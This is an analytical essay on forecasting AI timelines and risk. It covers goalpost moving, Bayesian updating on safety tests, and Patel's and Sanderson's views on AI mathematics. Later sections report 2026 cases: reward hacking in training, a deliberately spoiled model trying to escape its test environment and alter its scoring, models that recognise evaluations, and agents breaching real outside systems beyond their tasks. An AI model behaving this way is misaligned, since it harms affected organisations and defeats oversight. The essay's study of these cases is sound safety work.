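In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that it is sometimes rational to change the standard. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it couldn't. AI companies had overcome what he once considered the main obstacles (general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning) without producing AGI, which he defined roughly as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

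His main evidence was AI companies' revenue, which he estimated was four orders of magnitude too low. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought companies would spend trillions on AI that could do those workers' jobs. He didn't accept slow adoption as the explanation, because companies hire people all the time and a capable AI would be easier to bring in than a new employee, since it could read all the company's files in minutes.

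Patel thought the models lacked *continual learning*, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it. He gave the example of a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that her job includes many such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody can build special training for each one.

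This objection is stronger than saying that Gemini 3 only matches patterns, because it is based on work the model could not do. Patel's mistake was to be certain in 2020. If he had put the chance at 70%, he would have needed only an ordinary update when Gemini 3 fell short.

Patel also predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected to have moved the goalposts again by then, and to be saying that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". Someone who expects to do this should allow for it in the next reaction she states. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting estimate of the chance that clearing the next obstacle will be enough. The rule assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has failed to occur in all of n previous trials. AI had cleared three of Patel's obstacles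 without becoming AGI, so the estimate is 1/5, or 20%, which is far from certainty. The rule treats the obstacles as alike, which they may not be.

### A test for honest revision

A person who changes a stated reaction for a good reason can sound just like someone who refuses to be persuaded. Three conditions help to tell them apart:

1. She names the assumption behind her old reaction that turned out to be false.
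2. She would have accepted the same argument if it had favoured the other side.
3. She commits to a new observation that would change her mind.

Alexander's essay contains a good case to test them on. When he studied philosophy in about 2004, many philosophers thought a computer was probably conscious if it said so without having been deliberately programmed to. Language models now constantly say they are conscious unless companies train them not to, and most people dismiss it as imitation.

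The philosophers had assumed that a machine would have no reason to claim to be conscious unless it was. Training on human writing gives it another reason, so they can name the assumption that proved false. To be consistent, they must also disregard a model's denial that it is conscious, since its training explains the denial just as well. They also need to say what would persuade them now, perhaps a claim of consciousness from a model whose training text never mentioned the subject.

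The first condition works because a stated reaction stops applying for a particular reason, usually that the event came about in a way the forecaster didn't expect. Once she names the assumption that failed, other people can check whether it did fail and whether the old reaction would make sense if it were true. If the reaction wouldn't make sense even then, she has named the wrong assumption.

The second condition follows from conservation of expected evidence. Recall the forecaster whose 45% for AGI soon averaged 60% if AI solved a famous problem by general reasoning (70% likely) and 10% if it relied on narrow training. She may drop to 10% only if she would otherwise have risen to 60%. If she would have stayed at 45% after a solution by general reasoning, her real expected reaction was

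0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 10% = 34.5%

Anyone who allows herself to discount an achievement as a trick must also be ready to react more strongly than she announced when it isn't one.

This condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns what someone would have done if circumstances had been different. The best available evidence is a record of revisions in both directions.

Committing to a new observation matters because people can always invent an explanation that fits what has already happened, but a new prediction can fail. Someone who meets all three conditions can still be wrong about AI, but she and others will be able to find out.

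### What people said mathematics would show

Mathematics is a cleaner test of stated reactions than most subjects, because people can agree on whether the event occurred. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the communities checked the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, a statement experts had already vetted, and several proof checkers accepted the argument. The remaining disagreement is about what the proof implies.

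In 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. In the June 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel said this answer had proved wise. Sanderson explained that contestants can train for many of the problems. AI was already so good at geometry that it would have won gold in 2024 if the paper had contained more geometry and less combinatorics.

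Patel then asked whether AI could still be unable to do many jobs after solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Sanderson said it was hard to answer without knowing what the solution would look like, and used the Riemann hypothesis to describe two possibilities.

The solution might connect existing fields. The mathematician Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Dyson recognised it from the study of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both subjects could find such a link without a chance conversation. Sanderson thought finding such links was very different from what office work requires. Or the solution might need a new body of theory, as Fermat's Last Theorem did. Sanderson would be surprised if an AI able to build the right new theory didn't also affect the rest of the economy.

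Sanderson's stated reaction is well made, although it has no numbers. He gave it less than five months before the proof and made it depend on how the AI would find the solution.

From what mathematicians know so far, the proof looks more like a connection between existing ideas. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about a similar problem in a simpler setting. Alpöge replaced Stepanov's calculus technique, which doesn't work for whole numbers, with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. By Sanderson's reasoning, such a proof is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do office jobs.

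That conclusion is provisional, because nobody fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that he did not understand it yet either. According to *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make the proof easier to understand. If mathematicians find an important new theory in the proof, Sanderson's other answer will apply.

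Zvi reports that a prediction market's probability that someone will settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The rise multiplied the odds by at least 19. A trader who thought 5% was right could have given such a rise at most a 10% chance. The proof was surprising enough for a chance that low to be plausible, even if some of the Metaculus forecasts that had put it years away were out of date. Zvi still called the rise an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low.

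Other reactions can't be graded because they aren't about any particular claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, summed up his thoughts on the run of new proofs by repeating a two-word expletive four times, which clearly expresses surprise.

Someone who holds AI to a demanding standard has not necessarily changed that standard. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2026 that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields. He moved the goalposts only if he had earlier said that proofs would be enough. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* objects that nobody counts it as an intelligence explosion when AI goes from failing at addition to solving problems too hard for any human mathematician within three years. But the term usually means that AI is rapidly improving itself, and people who used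 it that way in 2023 can still do so without changing their standard.

### What changed Patel's mind

Patel has left an unusually full record of what he thought would count as evidence.

| When | What he was watching for | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in 2025, and he agreed that it wasn't AGI |
| About 2024 | AI that connects ideas from different fields to make discoveries | Reached in mathematics |
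| June 2025 | AI that does his company's taxes from start to finish (even odds by 2028) | Still open |
| June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person does (even odds by 2032) | Not reached |
| June 2026 | AI that poses important new problems or invents concepts that unify fields | Very little evidence, according to Ord |

The two bets come from Patel (2025), *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. In early 2026 he was still pressing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about continual learning (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*).

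In June 2026, after AI had found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture about distances between points, he told Sanderson that he was "totally moving the goalpost". He had once asked Amodei about this kind of discovery, but when it came, he looked for a harder benchmark instead of announcing a large update.

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

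He called the explosion of AI's abilities in mathematics a really important update. Hundreds of results had appeared, and OpenAI's models had solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. They solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid flow, that includes an outside force. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* dates OpenAI's statement to 8 September.

Neither METR's report on Anthropic nor the Riemann proof can have started the change in Patel's view, because both came after it. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) covers an interview of 15 October in which Patel already said that systems able to match people across all cognitive domains were "a couple years away". METR published its report, which his essay cites, three weeks later, and the Riemann proof came two weeks after that.

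So Patel was moved by evidence other than what he had said in 2025 he was waiting for. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published four days after the Riemann proof, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize Problems but could not be his video editor. He had changed his mind about whether AI needed to learn like a person before it could transform AI research.

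In December 2025, he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. A reader of the original post, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, replied that such systems would only need to speed up ordinary research. The reader argued that if they could do nearly all the coding and help with experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

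Patel now argues, similarly, that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, because it rewards persistence, draws on ideas from neighbouring fields and produces results that people can check. He accepts that models have mostly excelled at well-defined problems, but he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't value theory for its own sake. He replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem even without being able to ask profound questions.

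### Patel's two essays under the test

The December 2025 essay clearly meets the first condition. Patel had assumed that understanding, learning from examples and reasoning would be enough for most knowledge work, and he cited revenue as evidence that they weren't. He later shortened his timelines, which makes it more believable that he was not just protecting a sceptical view.

The essay's new commitments are less useful. His predictions for 2030 have a date, but they are partly predictions that he will remain unconvinced, and he doesn't say which abilities AI will still lack. Trillions of dollars in revenue would persuade him, but that might come only after AI had automated much of the economy. His earlier bets on taxes and learning on the job are more useful because they could be settled in AI's favor sooner.

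In the November 2026 essay, Patel rejects the assumption that AI must learn as people do before it can automate AI research. The mathematical results make that assumption less plausible but don't refute it. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answered, argued that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Mathematicians rarely face this problem when they check a proof. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

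His consistency is harder to judge. If mathematics is a preview of AI research, then a long stall in mathematics should have lengthened his timelines, and his argument allows for that. In June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, he said that the models' failings had lengthened his timelines. In November 2026, he still couldn't use a model as a video editor, but he gave that failure much less weight because he now expects automated research to supply the missing ability. By the same reasoning, a model that became a good video editor but was no better at research should impress him less than it once would have.

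He has committed to clear dates, with AI matching the best AI researchers by about the end of 2028 and the best experts in every field by 2030. But he did not say what scores on the measures he offered Wu would count as success or failure. A reader who shares his new view could complete it by writing down how far her timelines would lengthen if, at the end of 2028, AI companies still depended on people for their best research ideas.

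Some evidence will come sooner. In the debate Patel hosted in November, Erdil kept his 2040 median despite the results in mathematics, but he expected AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. If the robots still can't fold laundry by then, Erdil will have been too optimistic about a milestone he chose himself, and he will have to decide whether to move his median to a later year.

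## What evidence about AI risk could arrive in time

By the end of 2027, Erdil and Kokotajlo will know whose forecast for that year was closer. A forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% may never find out whether that was a good estimate. A severe enough catastrophe would leave no one alive to check it, and survival wouldn't show she was wrong, because she gave it an 80% chance.

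Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at 20%, another puts it at 2%, and you find them equally credible. If humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI, your credence in the 2% forecaster's view rises only from 50% to 55%, because that forecaster gave the outcome a 98% chance and the other gave it 80%. A catastrophe would favour the 20% forecaster by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. Timeline forecasts are easier to test in time because AI passes many milestones before the one being forecast.

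A forecast can be hard to test even when its deadline is short. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. If "reasonable" means 5%, he thinks there is a 95% chance that neither will happen in that time, so six months without either would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

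A useful sign has to leave time to act before the harm, and even a sign chosen in advance can take months to recognise. Anthropic's early-warning threshold, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company judged in August that it had not reached this threshold, though with less confidence than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this 16 weeks after that date, a serious delay for anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

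### Whether dangerous AI would give a warning

Some worried people expect almost no warning. They reason that an AI with harmful goals would understand that people retrain or switch off models that misbehave, so it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. They think the important evidence was theoretical and available years ago. In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes a long period when everything looks rosy and the sceptics feel smug, followed by sudden disaster. He calls such dangers "King Lear problems", after the king who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they are like only when he no longer has any power over them.

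Others expect smaller failures first, including Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton describes increasingly concerning incidents and expects much worse if companies keep up their pace without giving safety more weight. Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks some dangers would stay hidden until late, but that people should expect clues about others and search hard for those clues.

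Carlsmith also listed what a sceptic might expect to see over time: another slump in AI, better understanding of what happens inside models, training methods that let people supervise AI they can't fully follow, and no signs of deception or *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A sceptic who saw these things should feel increasingly safe.

The expectation about reward hacking was not met. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training in February after it noticed reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them. If these are ordinary engineering faults, as a sceptic could argue, their absence would not have been very reassuring either.

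### The symmetry rule

By conservation of expected evidence, if a sign of deception would raise your estimate of the danger, a fair search that finds none has to lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let s be the chance that a search finds a sign if the model is dangerous, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm if the model is safe. Then

odds of danger after a find = old odds × s/f

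odds of danger after a clean search = old odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

If a search never gives false alarms and would catch 90% of dangerous models, finding nothing cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by 90%. A search that would catch only 10% of them cuts the odds by just 10%. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of a scientist who thinks there is a tiny chance that God will appear before her in a tower of flames. Each moment this doesn't happen should make her more confident in her atheism, but only very slightly, because even if God exists, he was unlikely to appear at that moment.

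Carlsmith recalls a 2018 conversation in which someone worried about AI said offhand, roughly, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Carlsmith objects that evidence doesn't work like that.

A weaker version of the remark can be reasonable. Suppose the worrier puts the danger at 20%, and thinks a search has a 5% chance of finding something if the model is dangerous and a 1% chance if it is safe. A find would raise her estimate to 56%, while a clean search would lower it only to 19.3%. She could fairly say that a single clean search barely changes her estimate. But after 20 independent clean searches, it should be about 10%. If it is still 20%, she has been treating the searches as uninformative, and to be consistent she should not be alarmed by a find either.

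The rule applies equally to a sceptic who can't name any observation that would worry her. If nothing she might see before a catastrophe would raise her estimate, then nothing she sees can lower it, and she can't cite the years without disaster as a reason for calm. She is also committed to the claim that a world heading for catastrophe looks exactly like a safe one. Most sceptics would reject this no-warning view.

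Naming an observation that would raise an estimate also limits how low the estimate can consistently be today. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of AI doom below one in a thousand until the argument for it passes conventional academic review, for example with a paper in *Nature*. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper in the next ten years and would go above 1% if it appeared, today's estimate has to be above 0.1%, which contradicts the sceptic's claim to be below one in a thousand.

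### A clean safety test

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned. The developer runs a safety test that aligned models pass 95% of the time. How much a pass should change the forecaster's estimate depends on how often misaligned models also pass.

| Misaligned models pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 7.3% | 78% |
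| 60% | 13.6% | 67% |
| 90% | 19.1% | 33% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 20.7% | 4.8% |

In the first row, 6% of all models are misaligned and pass (20% × 30%), while 76% are aligned and pass (80% × 95%). The estimate after a pass is therefore 6/82, or 7.3%. In the third row it is 18/94, or 19.1%, so the developer can truthfully announce a pass that barely lowers the forecaster's estimate from 20%.

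The last row covers a misaligned model that is more careful on tests than an aligned one. A pass is then very slight evidence of misalignment, while a failure is evidence of alignment. Anyone who counts a spotless record as evidence of misalignment must also count an ordinary mistake as evidence of alignment, and few people seem willing to accept both.

Developers usually know how often ordinary models pass, but to measure the first column they need models they know to be misaligned. They can create such models deliberately. ITmedia reports that Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which reward hacking was possible. In simulations, this model then tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own scoring. Anthropic saw nothing comparably dangerous from the same model before that training, or from the models it had released.

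This is good evidence that such tests can catch at least one kind of misalignment. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a model that tries to avoid detection, because the spoiled model had learned to cheat for a higher score and may have had little incentive to hide it.

### Models that suspect they are in a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before companies release them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one such test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

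Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, and a misaligned model passes just as often when it suspects a test but only 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the misaligned model suspects half of the tests, its pass rate is 62.5%, and a pass lowers the forecaster's estimate that the model is misaligned from 20% to 14%. If it suspects 96% of them, its pass rate is 92.4%, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 19.6%. More tests of the same kind would add little evidence, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

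These figures are close to a worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in one, and an aligned model may have the same suspicion and behave as it otherwise would. The suspicion mainly reduces how much the test can show, and is not itself evidence of bad goals. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts this point in its August risk report. The company found that models in some scenarios had recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and it admitted that its measurements of this are imperfect.

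When a search finds no evidence of a danger, it can be unclear how reassuring that is. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. Anyone who would have been alarmed by spontaneous cases should have been somewhat reassured by the lack of evidence for them. But a model that is good at underperforming is also good at looking merely incapable, so the search was least likely to catch the most worrying cases.

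AISI has recorded how it expected searches like these to change. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report on how people might lose the ability to audit and monitor AI, based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) compared that outlook with AISI's tests since then. It found that many properties that let monitors catch an AI agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A forecaster who planned her reactions in the spring should therefore give a search that finds nothing in December less weight than she had intended.

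Anthropic's case for safety relies partly on having looked for misalignment and not found it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how the company trained the new models, and tests of the models themselves. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The first limitation directly weakens the evidence from tests, and may also weaken the argument from earlier models if the company trusted those models because they had passed similar tests.

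METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

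A forecaster who accepts this review can keep a low risk estimate for the models of summer 2026. That estimate is low mainly because those models have limited ability, so she can't apply it to much stronger ones.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems, or tried to, during security tests. In July, an agent that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models did something similar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

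Nobody appears to have published, before such an event, both a probability for it and the credence they would hold after it. The closest statements are more general. Carlsmith's imagined sceptic expected no signs of deception. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration said they would worry more if evaluators found dangerous abilities in AI. But the 2026 incidents are evidence about what models will do as well as what they can do, and the sceptics didn't distinguish between the two when they described how they would react.

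Companies had also looked for problems earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One of the four Anthropic incidents happened in January, before the study began, but the company didn't discover it until August.

Anthropic's discovery of the fourth incident illustrates the symmetry rule. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of records that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

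If we treat the four known incidents as a test of the wider search, it found all four. Laplace's rule of succession then gives it a chance of about 5/6 of finding a fifth, if one exists. Someone who thought a fifth incident was 50% likely before the search should lower that to about 14% after the search finds none. If the known incidents were unusually easy to spot and the search had only a 50% chance of finding a fifth, they should lower it to 33%.

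Anthropic's account of the incidents changed over time. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints about the company are listed in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says it told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the letter better. By the end of August, Anthropic was naming, in addition to the faulty tests, two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away evidence that conflicted with what they already believed, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

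The later account fits the facts better. In the four Anthropic cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, so human error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. In its own test, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that the institute had never seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

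Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the incidents. This is a rare published case of a developer updating a risk estimate on particular evidence, though readers can't work out a likelihood ratio from two ratings on an undefined scale. Other organisations mostly responded with actions. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest security tests and had resumed most of its testing by October.

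Critics drew opposite conclusions. Benton thought Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. It argues that training had rewarded undetected cheating, that developers had switched off the usual safeguards, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

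That last claim shows where these sceptics would look for a worrying sign, which many sceptics don't specify. But the article also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, and if no behaviour could count as misalignment, its absence from commercial products is not reassuring. Many worried people also share the article's explanation of the cheating, since they fear that training will reward behaviour nobody wanted.

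The forecasters who became much more alarmed that autumn seem to have reacted mainly to METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic, which Mother Jones names as the most influential new evidence. That report is about how soon very capable AI may come, while the incidents are about how it may behave.

Someone who had planned for the incidents could still reasonably update her views because of them. Suppose that at the start of 2026 she divided her credence among three views and asked how likely a serious incident would be that year under each.

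| View | Credence at the start | Chance of an incident | Credence after an incident | Credence after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses no serious danger | 60% | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| It is dangerous and gives early signs | 30% | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| It is dangerous and gives few early signs | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

An incident raises her credence that AI is dangerous from 40% to 70%, and a quiet year would have lowered it to 20%. After an incident, she thinks that any danger is probably the kind that produces warning signs, so she has more reason to invest in looking for them. After a quiet year, she would have put even odds on any danger being the kind that searches are bad at finding. An incident would have raised a sceptic's credence much less if the sceptic had given it a 60% chance even if AI is safe, because people misconfigure things.

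Her table for 2027 needs new numbers because the tests have changed. Anthropic now uses software that detects when a model tries to leave the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Fewer models will reach outside systems even if their behaviour hasn't improved, so a year without such incidents will be weak evidence of improvement. The number of blocked attempts per thousand tests would be more informative, if the company published it and the tests stayed similar.

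### What the 2022 tournament showed

If evidence about the danger is scarce, a forecaster might instead ask who has been right about AI so far. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated long-run risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also answered shorter-term questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

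Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters' error was larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. It puts the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

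The experts were more worried than the other group and more accurate about AI, but they were no more accurate across all the questions combined. Comparing two groups can't show that more worried individuals forecast more accurately, and the experts may have done better on AI simply because they followed the field.

Even if the link were strong, correcting the superforecasters' error about speed could close only part of the eightfold gap in risk. Suppose a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.38% had given advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and thought it the only source of the risk. If she became certain it would arrive, her estimate would double to 0.76%. The sceptics in the institute's later collaboration already put the chance of arrival at about 90%, so the same correction would raise their risk estimate by only about a tenth. To reach 3%, they would also have to decide that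 advanced AI is more dangerous than they thought, perhaps because it is coming sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

Forecasters showed the same bias in an earlier contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and some results fell in the far right tail of their forecast distributions. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The two contests overlap in time and share at least one test, so their forecasting failures are not independent.

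A superforecaster who has seen both results has good reason to expect faster progress than she is inclined to. Benchmark scores are almost no help with the other part of her estimate, how dangerous the resulting AI would be. Forecasters in a future tournament could predict how often models will try to leave their test environments, or how often deliberately misaligned models will pass a given safety test. Worried and sceptical forecasters might well give different answers, and both questions could be resolved within a year if developers agreed to publish the results.
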